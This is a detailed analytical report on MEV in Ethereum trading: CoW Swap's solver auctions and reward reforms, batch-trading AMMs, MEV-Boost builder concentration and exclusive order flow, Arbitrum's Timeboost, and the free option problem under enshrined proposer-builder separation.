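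The uniform price also does not cover the solver's own trade with the pool. The settlement is an ordinary transaction in a block, and the pool fills it at the price when it executes. If an attacker spent 15,000 USDC on ETH just before the settlement, the 4.55 ETH that the solver needs from the pool would cost 15,788 USDC instead of 14,286. The attacker could then sell the ETH and keep the difference of 1,502 USDC. Solvers therefore have to guard against sandwich attacks on their users' behalf, for example by using private channels such as MEV Blocker that bypass the public mempool.

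If an attack succeeds, the solver normally bears the loss. CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* explains that a reserve initially covers any shortfall and that CoW settles the account with the solver each week. But the solver can let the trade fail instead. On Ethereum, the penalty for most pairs is at most one basis point of the order's value, capped at $20, or about $4.50 for the two orders in the example. The users would lose nothing to the attacker but would have to wait for another auction.

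### An AMM that trades only in batches

Liquidity providers in the ordinary pools that solvers use still lose money to arbitrageurs whenever a pool's price goes stale. Canidio and Fritsch, who both worked with CoW Protocol, designed an AMM to prevent both these losses and sandwich attacks. It combines all the trades that arrive during a period and executes them at the price the pool will have after the trades.

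Suppose a pool with X ETH and Y USDC sells x ETH at a price p. Afterwards it holds X − x ETH and Y + px USDC, and its new price is the ratio of the two. Setting p equal to that ratio gives

p = Y/(X − 2x)

whereas an ordinary constant-product pool charges Y/(X − x). A trade therefore moves the price about twice as much. A buyer who was alone in the batch with 30,000 USDC would pay 3,600 USDC per ETH and receive 8.33 ETH, which is worse than the 9.09 from an ordinary pool.

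But arbitrageurs can join the same batch. As long as the batch price is above the 3,000 USDC at which they can buy ETH elsewhere, they profit by selling ETH into the batch, and each sale lowers the price for everyone. They stop when the price reaches 3,000. The buyer then receives 10 ETH, all of it from arbitrageurs, and the pool doesn't trade. A sandwich attack is pointless because the attacker's purchase and sale would execute at the same price, and other arbitrageurs would undo any attempt to move that price.

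Competition protects the liquidity providers too. When the outside price jumps from 3,000 to 3,300 USDC, an ordinary pool of this size loses 715 USDC to an arbitrageur. With the new design, arbitrageurs keep adding buy orders until the batch price reaches 3,300. The pool sells 4.55 ETH for 15,000 USDC, and nobody profits at its expense. Canidio and Fritsch called the design a function-maximizing AMM because, at any given price, the pool makes the trade that maximizes the product of its reserves rather than keeping that product constant.

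The result depends on two conditions. First, traders must not be able to split an order into many small trades that execute one after another, because they would then pay almost the same price as in an ordinary pool. Second, arbitrageurs must compete. Canidio and Fritsch assume there are many, all with ample capital and the same information. If only one could reach the batch, it would maximize its profit by buying just 2.33 ETH at 3,146 USDC each. It would make 357 USDC, half the ordinary pool's loss. The batch operator could create that situation by shutting out rivals.

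To estimate what liquidity providers would earn, Canidio and Fritsch simulated the design for 11 pairs of tokens, using prices from Binance, a centralized exchange, between April and October 2023. They assumed that only arbitrageurs traded with the simulated pools. For nine of the 11 pairs, returns were equal to or higher than those of the corresponding pools on Uniswap v3, a version of Uniswap that lets providers concentrate their money in a chosen price range. The differences were small, and the largest was 0.65 percent in Uniswap's favour. So over those months, the fees that Uniswap's providers earned from ordinary traders roughly offset their losses to arbitrageurs. The new design would need to attract some ordinary traders to do clearly better.

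No AMM of this kind existed when Canidio and Fritsch last revised the paper in January 2024, but CoW Swap and a startup called Sorella Labs had begun to develop one. CoW's auction can now treat certain AMM pools like users. Any gain a solver obtains for such a pool counts towards the solver's score, which gives solvers a reason to offer the pool a good price.

### Prices compared with ordinary pools

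*Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what CoW Swap's users receive. It covers trades between August 2023 and February 2024 on CoW Swap and two other solver-based exchanges, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion. For each trade, it simulates what the user would have received, after fees and transaction costs, from the largest Uniswap pool for the same tokens at the start of the same block.

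In trades between ETH and USDC, CoW Swap, 1inch Fusion and UniswapX all beat Uniswap v2, which follows the constant-product rule. Uniswap v3 was much harder to beat, and only CoW Swap did so consistently. On large trades, CoW Swap users received over 20 basis points more than the v3 pool would have given them, and in some cases nearly 150. The gain was about 5 to 10 basis points on 1inch Fusion and 0 to 10 on UniswapX.

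Most of the liquidity for PEPE, a memecoin, was in a v2 pool. On small trades, CoW Swap returned over 500 basis points more than the thin v3 pool would have, but it barely improved on the v2 pool unless the trade was large. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding the right pool.

An ordinary routing program can do that too, by splitting a trade among several pools, but the simulation used only one pool at a time, so it can't separate the benefit of the auction from the benefit of routing. Bachu, Wan and Moallemi, cited in Canidio and Henneke's *Combinatorial Auctions without a Numeraire* (2024), compared solvers with Uniswap's own routing program and found an improvement of only 4 to 5 basis points. Their study covered UniswapX and 1inch Fusion, but not CoW Swap.

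Yuminaga and colleagues also left out the cost of waiting for a batch and the orders that solvers never filled. Solvers could afford to offer better prices because the exchanges subsidized them. CoW Swap was giving them 16 million of its COW tokens a year. These omissions make CoW Swap look better than it was. However, the comparison also leaves out any sandwich attacks that CoW Swap's users avoided, since nobody sandwiches a simulated trade, and this makes CoW Swap look worse.

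Little of the improvement came from users trading with each other. Yuminaga and colleagues cite a master's thesis by Vigan Lladrovci that found a negligible number of direct matches on CoW Swap. In their own data, over 85 percent of CoW Swap's executed trades went through AMMs. On UniswapX, over 85 percent of volume came from professional market makers' own inventory. The buyer in the worked example would therefore usually have no matching seller and would rely on solvers outbidding each other. If ETH costs 3,000 USDC elsewhere, a solver that can buy it there could offer the buyer almost 10 ETH, which is more than the buyer received in the batch with the seller. But the solver doesn't need to offer that much unless a rival might.

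### The reward reform of December 2025

CoW pays winning solvers a reward calculated much as in a second-price auction. The winner receives the difference between the auction's score and what the score would have been without its bids. Suppose the best solver can deliver 10.00 ETH to a user and its closest rival 9.96. If the best solver bids 10.00, it earns a reward of 0.04 ETH. If it bids 9.97 and keeps 0.03 ETH, the reward falls to 0.01 and its total is still 0.04, so it gains nothing by bidding less than it can deliver.

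A cap on the reward changes this. Before the reform, CoW paid at most about 0.012 ETH per auction on Ethereum. Under that cap, the solver in the example would earn 0.012 ETH by bidding 10.00 but still 0.04 ETH by bidding 9.97, so the user would probably lose the 0.03 ETH.

CoW Protocol's *CIP-74*, the proposal behind the reform, replaced the fixed cap with one equal to the protocol fees from the winner's trades. It also introduced a fee of two basis points on trading volume. CoW wanted to let solvers earn more from valuable trades and to stop paying more in rewards on small trades than it collected in fees. If the volume fee were the only fee and ETH cost $3,000, the new cap would be higher than the old one for orders above $180,000 and lower for smaller ones.

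The change took effect around 8 December 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, used it as a natural experiment on who wins the auctions. He collected each solver's daily share of trading value for 395 days, from March 2025 to March 2026, fitted trends before and after the reform, and measured the jump between them. His main measure was the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 if one solver handles everything and 0.1 if ten solvers have equal shares.

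After adjusting for trends, the index jumped by 0.055 and the largest solver's share by 8.2 percentage points. Without that adjustment, the index rose from 0.176 to 0.241, which is equivalent to going from nearly six equal-sized solvers to about four. The number of active solvers stayed at around 22. The largest break in the series came within four days of the reform. On UniswapX, whose rules hadn't changed, concentration also jumped, but more than three weeks after the reform and because of a different firm.

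Almost all of the overall increase came from one solver, Rizzolver. When Zhang removed it from the data, the increase in the index shrank to 0.004 and the top share fell by 2.2 points instead of rising. A firm that expanded that week for its own reasons would have produced much the same result.

Zhang therefore puts more weight on a shift by order size. The table shows the jump in the index for each size of order.

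| Order size | All solvers | Without Rizzolver |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Over $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Concentration fell for small orders and rose for the largest, with or without Rizzolver. This is consistent with the reform making large orders more rewarding for solvers with plenty of capital. But the statistical test is weak. Four groups can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect ranking has a one in 24 chance of arising by luck, which is the reported significance of 0.042.

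The explanation is also unproven. In Zhang's model, the volume fee can't change who wins because it affects every solver equally. The capped reward in the model is also the same for every solver, so it shouldn't change the winner either. Larger rewards might still encourage well-funded solvers to invest in handling large orders, but the model doesn't include such investment. CoW provided a further test in February 2026, when it cut the volume fee on pairs of tokens with closely linked prices from 2 to 0.3 basis points. If the explanation were right, large orders in those pairs should have become less concentrated. The estimate showed a decrease in concentration, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

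Zhang detected no change in the average price users received, but with his data he could reliably detect only changes of about seven basis points or more. The new fee was two basis points, so users could have borne all of it without his detecting the effect.

### Whether solvers return the gains to users

Solvers, like searchers, see orders before they execute and choose how to fill them. A solver can keep part of the gap between the user's limit and the best available price, much as a sandwich attacker does. The usual reply is that rivals see the same orders, so a solver that keeps too much will lose the auction.

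That competition returns more to users when the second-best solver is stronger. Canidio and Henneke, who work at CoW Protocol, model two traders with one order each and two solvers, each better at filling a different order. If each order has its own auction, the specialist only has to beat a weaker rival and can return little to the trader. Auctioning the orders together makes the two specialists compete with each other, so they return more in total, though one trader may get most of the gain. The fairness filter limits that risk, but in one version of the model, a much stronger solver can use it to get its rival's batched bid disqualified and then win both orders with a low bid.

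CoW Swap has had more competition than similar exchanges. According to Yuminaga and colleagues, its largest solver had about 25 percent of the market and the next five about 10 percent each, while two firms handled over 90 percent of the volume on UniswapX. Even after the reform, the largest solver's share on CoW Swap averaged just under 40 percent. Market shares are an imperfect guide because a solver that wins most auctions by a narrow margin still returns nearly everything to users.

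CoW's own revenue and payouts are easier to trace. CoW Protocol's *CIP-74 Retrospective*, which covers the first six weeks, reports that protocol fees rose from about 2 to 5.6 basis points of trading volume. Volume fell by more than CoW had expected, largely because bots that traded closely linked tokens left. Part of the increase in fees therefore probably reflects the loss of low-fee trades. CoW Protocol's *CIP-85*, a further reform proposed in 2026, puts solvers' rewards on Ethereum at 45 to 70 percent of protocol revenue since October 2025. These figures suggest that solvers received roughly 2.5 to 4 basis points of trading volume in rewards. Solvers may also have kept money from the trades, but none of these sources measures that.

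Users pay for those rewards through the fees. At 5.6 basis points, the buyer with 30,000 USDC would pay about 17 USDC. A sandwich attack could cost the same buyer about 270 USDC with a 1 percent slippage limit. But the fee applies to every trade, and most trades on ordinary pools are not attacked. At these figures, a user saves money only if more than about one in 16 such trades would otherwise be sandwiched, or if solvers find better prices than the user could.

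After CIP-74, solvers earned little on small orders because the fees were too low to fund much of a reward. In a forum thread, *Second price auction is broken for small orders since CIP-74*, one solver complained of being barely profitable at times while generating seven to ten times as much revenue for CoW. CoW calculated that the solver handling the most small trades had earned 3.3 ETH from them in under three months, and would have earned 25.3 ETH under CIP-85. CIP-85 set aside half of protocol revenue for solvers and paid whatever the auctions didn't use to those that bid consistently. Since June 2026, each solver's share of that remainder has depended on how much it offers users and how reliably it settles the trades it wins, so a solver can now earn something for a good bid that loses.

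## MEV-Boost: selling the right to order blocks on Ethereum

CoW Swap makes solvers compete for users' orders, while MEV-Boost makes builders compete for whole blocks. The winning builder's bid goes to the validator who proposes the block, not to the traders whose orders are in it. Flashbots, a company that develops MEV software, had MEV-Boost ready for 15 September 2022, when Ethereum replaced miners with validators. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* that by December 2025, more than 92 percent of blocks came through MEV-Boost.

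MEV-Boost puts proposer-builder separation (PBS) into practice without changing Ethereum's rules. PBS is meant to keep large validators from earning more per block than small ones. Finding the most profitable order for a block takes capital, fast machines and skilled staff, which a large staking company can afford and a hobbyist with one validator can't. If large validators earned more per block, they would grow faster than small ones until a few firms ran the network. Under PBS, builders do the skilled work, and the hobbyist can sell the right to order a block for the same price as the company.

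PBS was also meant to prevent censorship, because a proposer who never sees a block's contents can't give in to pressure to exclude someone's transactions. Neither aim requires reducing traders' losses, and a builder may include sandwich attacks to raise its bid.

### One slot, from bundle to published block

Ethereum adds a block in each 12-second slot, and the auction for a slot begins during the one before. Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*, describe how it runs:

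1. A searcher finds an opportunity and sends one or more builders a bundle, which is a list of transactions that must execute in a fixed order. The bundle includes a payment to the builder.
2. Each builder combines bundles with other private transactions and the public mempool to make the most valuable block it can. The last transaction in the block pays the proposer the amount of the builder's bid.
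3. The builder sends the block to relays. A relay normally checks that the block is valid and pays what the bid promises, and then publishes the amount. Rival builders see it and can bid more.
4. The proposer's software asks each relay for its best offer. It receives the amount and the block's header, which identifies the block without revealing the transactions.
5. The proposer signs the header of the highest offer. Signing a second block for the same slot would prove misconduct, and the network would penalize it.
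6. The relay releases the full block to the network.

The proposer signs the block without seeing its contents because a proposer who could read it first might copy the searcher's trades and keep the profit. Builders and proposers don't trust each other, so both have to trust the relay. A planned change to Ethereum's rules would make the relay unnecessary.

The sandwich attack from the background section earned 2,912 USDC, or 0.97 ETH at 3,000 USDC per ETH. Suppose the searcher offers the builder 90 percent of that, and the block's other transactions add 0.05 ETH in tips. The block is then worth 0.92 ETH to a builder that has the bundle and 0.05 ETH to one that doesn't.

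| | Several builders have the bundle | Only one builder has it |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher keeps | 0.10 ETH | 0.10 ETH |
| Builder keeps | almost nothing | 0.86 ETH |
| Proposer receives | 0.92 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| User's shortfall | 0.81 ETH | 0.81 ETH |

If several builders have the bundle, they bid the price up to nearly 0.92 ETH. If only one has it, that builder can win with a bid of 0.06 ETH and refund part of the remaining 0.86 ETH to the searcher. An exclusive deal can therefore leave the builder and searcher better off at the proposer's expense.

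The value of a real block can be split just as unevenly. In October 2024, a builder called Titan received transactions worth 55.5 ETH from Banana Gun, a bot that trades for its users through the messaging app Telegram. Yang, Nayak and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market*, found that Titan won the block containing them with a bid of 2.8 ETH, a hundred times the next-highest bid, leaving 52.7 ETH for Titan and Banana Gun to share.

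### Promises and results in the first six months

Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues (2023), in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, compared the goals of PBS with what happened. They collected 1.4 million blocks from September 2022 to March 2023 and the records of eleven relays. MEV-Boost's share of blocks rose from about 20 percent on the first day to over 85 percent within seven weeks.

Proposers who used MEV-Boost earned much more than those who built their own blocks. Even at the 25th percentile, MEV-Boost users generally earned more than self-builders at the 75th. Validators chose whether to use MEV-Boost, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But relays offer the same bids to large and small validators, so the earnings gap is good evidence that small validators gained access to income they could hardly have earned alone. At the time, proposers also received on average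 more than ten times as much per block as builders kept.

Relays were less dependable than the design assumes. Proposers received 98.7 percent of the value relays promised them, and nearly all of the shortfall came from two relays. In October 2022, a builder noticed that the relay Manifold wasn't checking payments, and submitted blocks with false bids. Proposers signed 184 of them and got nothing. Another relay, Eden, announced a block as worth 278 ETH, but it paid the proposer 0.16 ETH.

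PBS also failed to prevent censorship. Transactions from addresses under US sanctions were twice as likely to appear in blocks built outside MEV-Boost as in blocks built through it. Proposers couldn't see a block's transactions before signing it, but builders and relays could. Several relays, including Flashbots' relay, had announced they would comply with the sanctions.

### Why builders need exclusive order flow

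In those first months, 133 builders took part, and the three largest together built just over half of all blocks. Öz and colleagues studied 1.19 million MEV-Boost blocks from a year later (October 2023 to March 2024) and found that beaverbuild, rsync and Titan had built 80 percent of them.

These three builders received an unusually large share of their revenue from transactions that never appeared in the public mempool. Across all builders, such transactions used 20 percent of block capacity but supplied 67 percent of block value. Öz and colleagues call these transactions "exclusive", although a searcher may send the same bundle privately to several builders. For the MEV strategies they could identify, 99 percent of the volume bypassed the public mempool.

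Searchers have good reasons to favour large builders. A bundle earns nothing unless its builder wins the slot, and many opportunities disappear by the next block. A bundle sent to a builder that wins 30 percent of slots is thirty times as likely to get into the next block as one sent to a builder that wins 1 percent. A searcher could send the bundle to every builder, but any of them could read it and copy the strategy.

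A new builder therefore starts with mostly public transactions, which its rivals also have, and can win only by paying proposers more than its blocks are worth. Three of the ten largest builders did this in more than three quarters of the blocks they won. One of them, tbuilder, had an average margin of −41 percent, while beaverbuild's was 5.4 percent. Öz and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because a builder needs exclusive order flow to make a profit, and market share to attract that order flow.

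Their evidence is a correlation between market share and profit margin among ten firms, which can't show which came first. Builders can also profit without being large. A tiny one named "I can haz block?" kept about 40 percent of its blocks' value.

Zhang and colleagues later tested for exclusivity more directly. They treated all the transactions sent to one program on the blockchain as a single flow, and measured how far each flow's payments departed from builders' market shares:

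D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the flow's payments that goes to builder i, and qᵢ is that builder's share of the market. A flow that pays builders in proportion to their market shares scores zero, while one that pays only a single builder with a quarter of the market scores ln 4, about 1.39. The researchers then weighted each score by the flow's total payments, so that a few transactions that happened to go to one builder wouldn't count as an exclusive deal.

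Between September 2023 and August 2025, 75 exclusive flows supplied 71 percent of builders' revenue from trading. The 71 percent figure may be too high, because the weighting used to identify exclusive flows also lets a very large flow qualify with only a moderate preference for one builder.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the market shares of Titan and beaverbuild moved closely with their exclusive revenue until October 2024, but much less closely afterwards. They conclude that exclusive deals helped the two builders become dominant, but that the builders no longer depended on steady income from such deals. This conclusion also rests on correlations. Small builders with sudden gains in exclusive revenue did not grow, which suggests order flow alone isn't enough.

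### What proposers lose

In an ascending auction, the winner only has to beat the runner-up. To measure what this costs proposers, Yang and colleagues needed the losing bids, which the blockchain doesn't record. They collected the amounts of about 12 billion bids from relays between September 2022 and October 2024. One relay also gave them the full blocks behind the bids in 301,479 auctions from 2023, with more than a thousand bids per auction. They used these to calculate what each block was worth to its builder.

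Let V₁ be the value of the best block in an auction and V₂ the value of the best block from any other builder. They distinguish two losses:

- The loss from inequality is V₁ − V₂. Competition can't recover it, because no rival can afford to bid more than V₂.
- The loss from weak bidding is V₂ minus the winning bid, if the winning bid is below V₂.

In the example with the exclusive bundle, V₁ is 0.92 ETH, V₂ is 0.05 ETH and the winning bid is 0.06 ETH. The proposer loses 0.87 ETH to inequality and nothing to weak bidding.

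Actual auctions in 2023 showed the same pattern in milder form. The winning bid was at least V₂ in 92 percent of them. Weak bidding cost proposers between 0.5 and 1.7 percent, depending on the week, and inequality cost them between 5.6 and 11.5 percent.

For 2024, the researchers had no full blocks from losing bidders, so they compared the value of each winning block with its bid. This gives a minimum estimate of the loss, since a losing builder may have had a more valuable block. The median daily loss was 4.1 percent of block value before 2024 and 21.2 percent during 2024. By then, two builders, Titan and beaverbuild, were producing more than 85 percent of blocks.

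The increase came largely from new exclusive deals. To identify them, Yang and colleagues estimated what a rival builder could have earned by combining a provider's transactions with public ones. If this amount was at least 15 percent above the second-highest bid, they inferred that no rival had received the provider's transactions. In tests on four known partnerships, the method identified the right builder in 96 to 99 percent of cases.

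By this measure, Banana Gun's exclusive flow to Titan accounted for about a third of proposers' estimated losses in 2024, some 17,500 ETH. Banana Gun sent most of its transactions to several builders and seems to have sent only especially valuable ones to Titan alone.

Traders may recover some of the money that proposers lose. Titan may refund part of it to Banana Gun, which could pass it on to its users. These payments can happen outside the blockchain, so nobody knows how much traders get back.

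### CEX-DEX profits and ties to builders

CEX-DEX arbitrage is another major source of exclusive flow. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) studied 7.2 million of these trades from August 2023 to March 2025. The $233.8 million figure in the background section comes from this study and works out to about $32 per trade.

Only the Ethereum half of each trade is public, so the researchers priced the other half using Binance quotes from shortly after the block. For each searcher, they chose the delay that gave the highest typical return, such as half a second for the firm SCP and one and a half seconds for the trading company Wintermute. The result is an upper estimate because it does not account for how a searcher's own trades move prices on Binance.

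The table shows what happened to the revenue, in millions of dollars. Kayle is the researchers' name for an anonymous searcher.

| Searcher | Main builder | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | rsync | 71.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 |
| SCP | beaverbuild | 71.1 | 57.4 | 13.7 |
| Kayle | Titan | 28.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| 16 others | various | 63.0 | 23.2 | 39.8 |
| Total | | 233.8 | 143.7 | 90.1 |

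The three largest of the 19 searchers earned 73 percent of the revenue over the whole period and about 90 percent by early 2025. They kept 29 percent of what they earned, while the other 16 kept 63 percent of theirs.

That difference doesn't mean the largest searchers faced tougher competition, because SCP and beaverbuild are parts of the same business, as are Wintermute and rsync. When SCP pays beaverbuild, the money stays within the business and lets beaverbuild bid more for the block. SCP paid beaverbuild nearly 90 percent of its revenue from trades in beaverbuild's blocks, and beaverbuild didn't pass all of this on to proposers. Over the period, beaverbuild made a profit of $66.7 million from all types of order flow, while SCP made $11.1 million from its trades in those blocks. Titan, which doesn't own a searcher, made $92.4 million before any refunds it may have paid privately.

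Wu and colleagues also present evidence that searchers and builders help each other grow. From June to September 2024, Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks, as a share of all CEX-DEX volume, rose and fell with Titan's market share (a correlation of 0.74). Part of the correlation is automatic, because Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks increase whenever Titan wins more blocks. Kayle's payments are stronger evidence. Kayle sent Titan its more profitable trades, gave it a larger share of the revenue, and paid it about twice as much in total as it paid all other builders combined. During the same months, rsync's market share fell below 5 percent.

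The $233.8 million came mainly from AMMs' liquidity providers. MEV-Boost passed part of it to validators but returned none of it to the pools.

### BuilderNet and the market in 2026

BuilderNet is the main attempt to reduce this concentration. Flashbots, beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind launched it in late 2024, when beaverbuild and Titan made most of Ethereum's blocks. Blockworks' *Flashbots' BuilderNet to address Ethereum block builder centralization* reported that BuilderNet was also meant to return more MEV and fees to users.

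Several operators run BuilderNet together and share the order flow they receive. Each runs the block-building program inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading the data inside. A searcher can therefore send bundles to all the operators without trusting each one not to copy them. If many searchers did so, a builder would no longer need private deals to get valuable transactions.

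Most of the valuable flow went elsewhere. In 2025, beaverbuild closed its own builder, which had about 40 percent of the market, and moved to BuilderNet. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, traced what its main suppliers did next:

- SCP sent its trades only to BuilderNet and lost ground to rival arbitrageurs.
- Maestro, another Telegram trading bot, followed beaverbuild to BuilderNet but has preferred Titan since about February 2026.
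- jaredfromsubway, a bot that makes sandwich attacks, began sending its bundles to all the larger builders.

Wintermute had already scaled back its own builder, rsync. Around November 2025, Wintermute apparently became one of Titan's exclusive partners, and rsync stopped operating the next month.

Rosenmayr and Samadi work at Greenfield, an investment firm with stakes in Titan's parent company and in CoW Protocol. Their data are public, but their explanation for these moves favours Titan. They argue that BuilderNet was slower and that its operators had to run standard software, so they couldn't offer large customers the special services that Titan did. Zhang and colleagues criticise BuilderNet because its operators cooperate instead of bidding against each other and because its hardware requirements make it harder for new operators to join.

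The market was still highly concentrated in mid-2026. The last row of the table comes from Rated's *PBS Landscape* dashboard and covers roughly one day's blocks.

| Period | Largest builders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to March 2023 | Three with just over half | Heimbach and colleagues |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Three with 80% | Öz and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Two with over 85% | Yang and colleagues |
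| Around June 2026 | Titan 51%, BuilderNet 30%, Quasar 16% | Rated |

In early 2023, the builder market scored about 0.17 on the Herfindahl index used in the previous section, equivalent to six equal-sized builders. The 2026 shares give a score of about 0.37, equivalent to fewer than three. In August 2026, Titan was still building about half of all blocks.

Block counts understate Titan's position. Rosenmayr and Samadi measured each builder's surplus, which is what it has left from a block after paying the proposer. Titan collected 80 to 85 percent of the total surplus. For every dollar it paid proposers, it had more than 80 cents left over, compared with about 20 cents for most other builders. These figures are an upper limit on profit, because builders often later refund part of the surplus to searchers and trading bots.

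Quasar, the newest of the three large builders, has grown mostly by winning blocks on which it makes almost no profit. When Flashbots' own BuilderNet operation lost money on a block, it often paid over $100 more than the block was worth. BuilderNet has therefore kept a large share of blocks from going to Titan, but it has not attracted most of the exclusive flow. Titan's main rival gave up its own builder to join BuilderNet.

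### Timeboost: an auction for a head start

The rollup Arbitrum sells a more limited privilege. Its single operator processes transactions in order of arrival, and other traders can't see them beforehand. Under Timeboost, introduced in April 2025, ordinary transactions wait 200 milliseconds. Each minute, Arbitrum auctions the right to skip that delay, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The winner can be first to react to a price change but can't rearrange other people's trades. Most of the proceeds go to the organization that governs Arbitrum.

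In *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) examined 151,000 of these auctions from April to July 2025. Two bidders won more than 90 percent of them. About 22 percent of the transactions sent through the fast lane failed, so the auction hadn't ended the practice of sending many transactions in the hope that one succeeds. Competition and revenue also declined over the period.

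Timeboost shows that selling priority can lead to concentration even when the winner can't see other people's orders or sequence a whole block. It captures some arbitrage revenue for Arbitrum, but the liquidity providers on the other side of those trades still lose money.

### Small validators, users and the balance of power

Small validators have gained. From the start of 2024 to the summer of 2026, validators received $1.36 billion through MEV-Boost, while builders' surplus was $404 million. Exclusive deals reduce proposers' earnings, but they affect all validators that sell their blocks, large or small. Yang and colleagues warn that growing losses could lead large validators to build their own blocks again, which would bring back the advantage that PBS was meant to remove. There was little sign of that at the end of 2025, when more than nine in ten blocks still went through the auction.

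There is no comparable evidence that users lost less. Heimbach and colleagues found considerably more MEV transactions in MEV-Boost blocks than in others. This shows that the auction didn't keep attacks out, though it doesn't prove that MEV-Boost caused extra ones, since searchers send their bundles to builders. Even a relay whose operator promised to filter out front-running passed on blocks with 2,002 sandwich attacks.

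Among the senders that Rosenmayr and Samadi tracked, jaredfromsubway paid the most in priority fees in the month they examined. Because it offers its bundles to all the larger builders, competition among them should pass most of its payments to validators, as in the first column of the worked example. This is a clear case of relocation, because the auction spreads the proceeds of sandwich attacks more widely among validators while the victims pay as much as before. Some users do get refunds through separate order-flow auctions.

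Daily payments to validators have fallen. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* attributes this to network improvements and also points to private transactions and competition from other networks, none of which is an effect of the block auction.

The auction has reduced one kind of waste, because losing bids for a block don't take up space on the blockchain, whereas failed transactions did in the bidding wars of 2018. But part of the competition has moved to equipment. According to *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, published on Flashbots' forum, leading builders have moved their machines closer to relays to respond faster.

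Power has clearly shifted to builders. Builders that excluded sanctioned transactions made more than half of Ethereum's blocks until July 2024, when beaverbuild stopped excluding them. Zhang and colleagues consider concentration among builders inevitable under PBS, because a bid that is 0.001 ETH too low earns nothing, and each win helps a builder attract more order flow.

Rosenmayr and Samadi reply that builders can't lock their suppliers in, citing the searchers and bots that changed builders in 2025 and 2026. Those moves show that Titan has to keep its suppliers satisfied. But the largest moves either favoured Titan or spread order flow across the existing builders, and none has yet produced a rival with comparable access to valuable transactions.

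## Enshrined proposer-builder separation: moving the sale into Ethereum's rules

Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) 7732 is a planned change that would let validators sell blocks to builders without a relay. Under MEV-Boost, proposers have to trust relays to check that bids are genuine, which the relay Manifold failed to do in 2022. With EIP-7732, the network would check that the builder can pay, then collect the payment and record whether the block's contents arrived. Developers call this enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS) because the sale would become part of the protocol.

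The change is also meant to increase capacity. It would extend the time for spreading a block's data from two seconds to about nine, according to *Glamsterdam*, the Ethereum project's explainer on the upgrade that includes ePBS.

### A slot without a relay

At present the network receives a block as one package. *EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024) would split it in two. The proposer would publish a small block containing the builder's signed bid, and the builder would publish the transactions later. The bid includes a price and a cryptographic fingerprint of the transactions, so the builder can't change them afterwards.

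Builders must deposit at least 1 ETH with the network, and their payments come out of this balance. The balance has to cover the new bid and all the builder's unpaid bids, plus 1 ETH. A builder bidding 0.92 ETH for the block with the sandwich attack in the previous section would need at least 1.92 ETH. For each slot, a committee of 512 validators reports whether the block's contents arrived on time.

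| Time in slot | Builder delivers | Builder withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Proposer publishes the block with the bid | Same |
| By 3 seconds | Validators vote for the proposer's block | Same |
| By 6 seconds | Builder publishes the contents | Builder publishes nothing |
| By 9 seconds | Committee reports that the contents arrived | Committee reports them missing |
| 12 seconds | Next proposer builds on the contents | Next proposer builds on an empty block |
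| Result | Trades execute, proposer gets 0.92 ETH | No trades execute, proposer gets 0.92 ETH |

If the builder delivers the contents, the next block settles the payment. If it doesn't, the network still takes the 0.92 ETH, as long as validators holding at least 60 percent of the stake assigned to the slot voted for the proposer's block in time. This condition protects the builder if the proposer publishes too late for the contents to have a fair chance of acceptance, because the builder can then keep them private and owe nothing.

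The committee is harder to corrupt than a single relay. D'Amato and colleagues calculate that an attacker with 35 percent of all stake would wait 205,000 years on average to control a majority of a committee. Builders have less protection against proposers who work together. A group that controls consecutive blocks and more than 20 percent of the stake could remove a builder's contents from the chain and still make the builder pay.

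### The builder's free option

Under MEV-Boost, the relay already has the whole block and releases it as soon as the proposer signs. Under ePBS, the builder has several seconds to decide whether to publish the block's contents. Suppose its block buys 100 ETH from AMMs at 3,000 USDC each, and the builder plans to sell the ETH on Binance. If the price there rises to 3,003, the builder publishes the contents and makes 300 USDC. If it falls to 2,997, the builder withholds them and avoids losing 300. It owes the bid in both cases, so the bid doesn't affect the decision.

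Such a right to complete or abandon a trade is an option, and traders normally pay for one. This one is called a "free option" because the builder pays no penalty beyond the bid.

The most profitable way to use it is to hold back a blob, one of the large packets of data that rollups publish on Ethereum. A block counts as delivered only if its blobs arrive too, and they may arrive later than the transactions. A builder can therefore publish the transactions on time and keep watching the price before deciding whether to release the blob. If the builder then abandons the block, its private transactions are already public, and the next builder could exploit them.

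Mazorra, Öz and colleagues (2025), in *The Free Option Problem of ePBS*, worked out how a builder would trade if it had this option. Take a constant-product pool whose price already matches the outside market. Without the option, an arbitrageur has no reason to trade. With it, and with nothing else of value in the block, the builder's best purchase is about

0.61 · σ · L

where L is the value of the ETH in the pool and σ is the volatility of its price over the option's lifetime. The purchase pushes the pool's price above the outside price by 1.22σ, and the builder completes it only if the outside price rises far enough.

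The builder gains what the liquidity providers lose, which in this simple case is about 0.1 · σ² · L per block. Like LVR, this amount grows with the square of volatility. For pools holding $300 million of ETH and an option lasting eight seconds, it is about $7 per block at a daily volatility of 5 percent and about $112 at 20 percent. Competition between builders could pass some of it to proposers through higher bids, but none would return to the pools.

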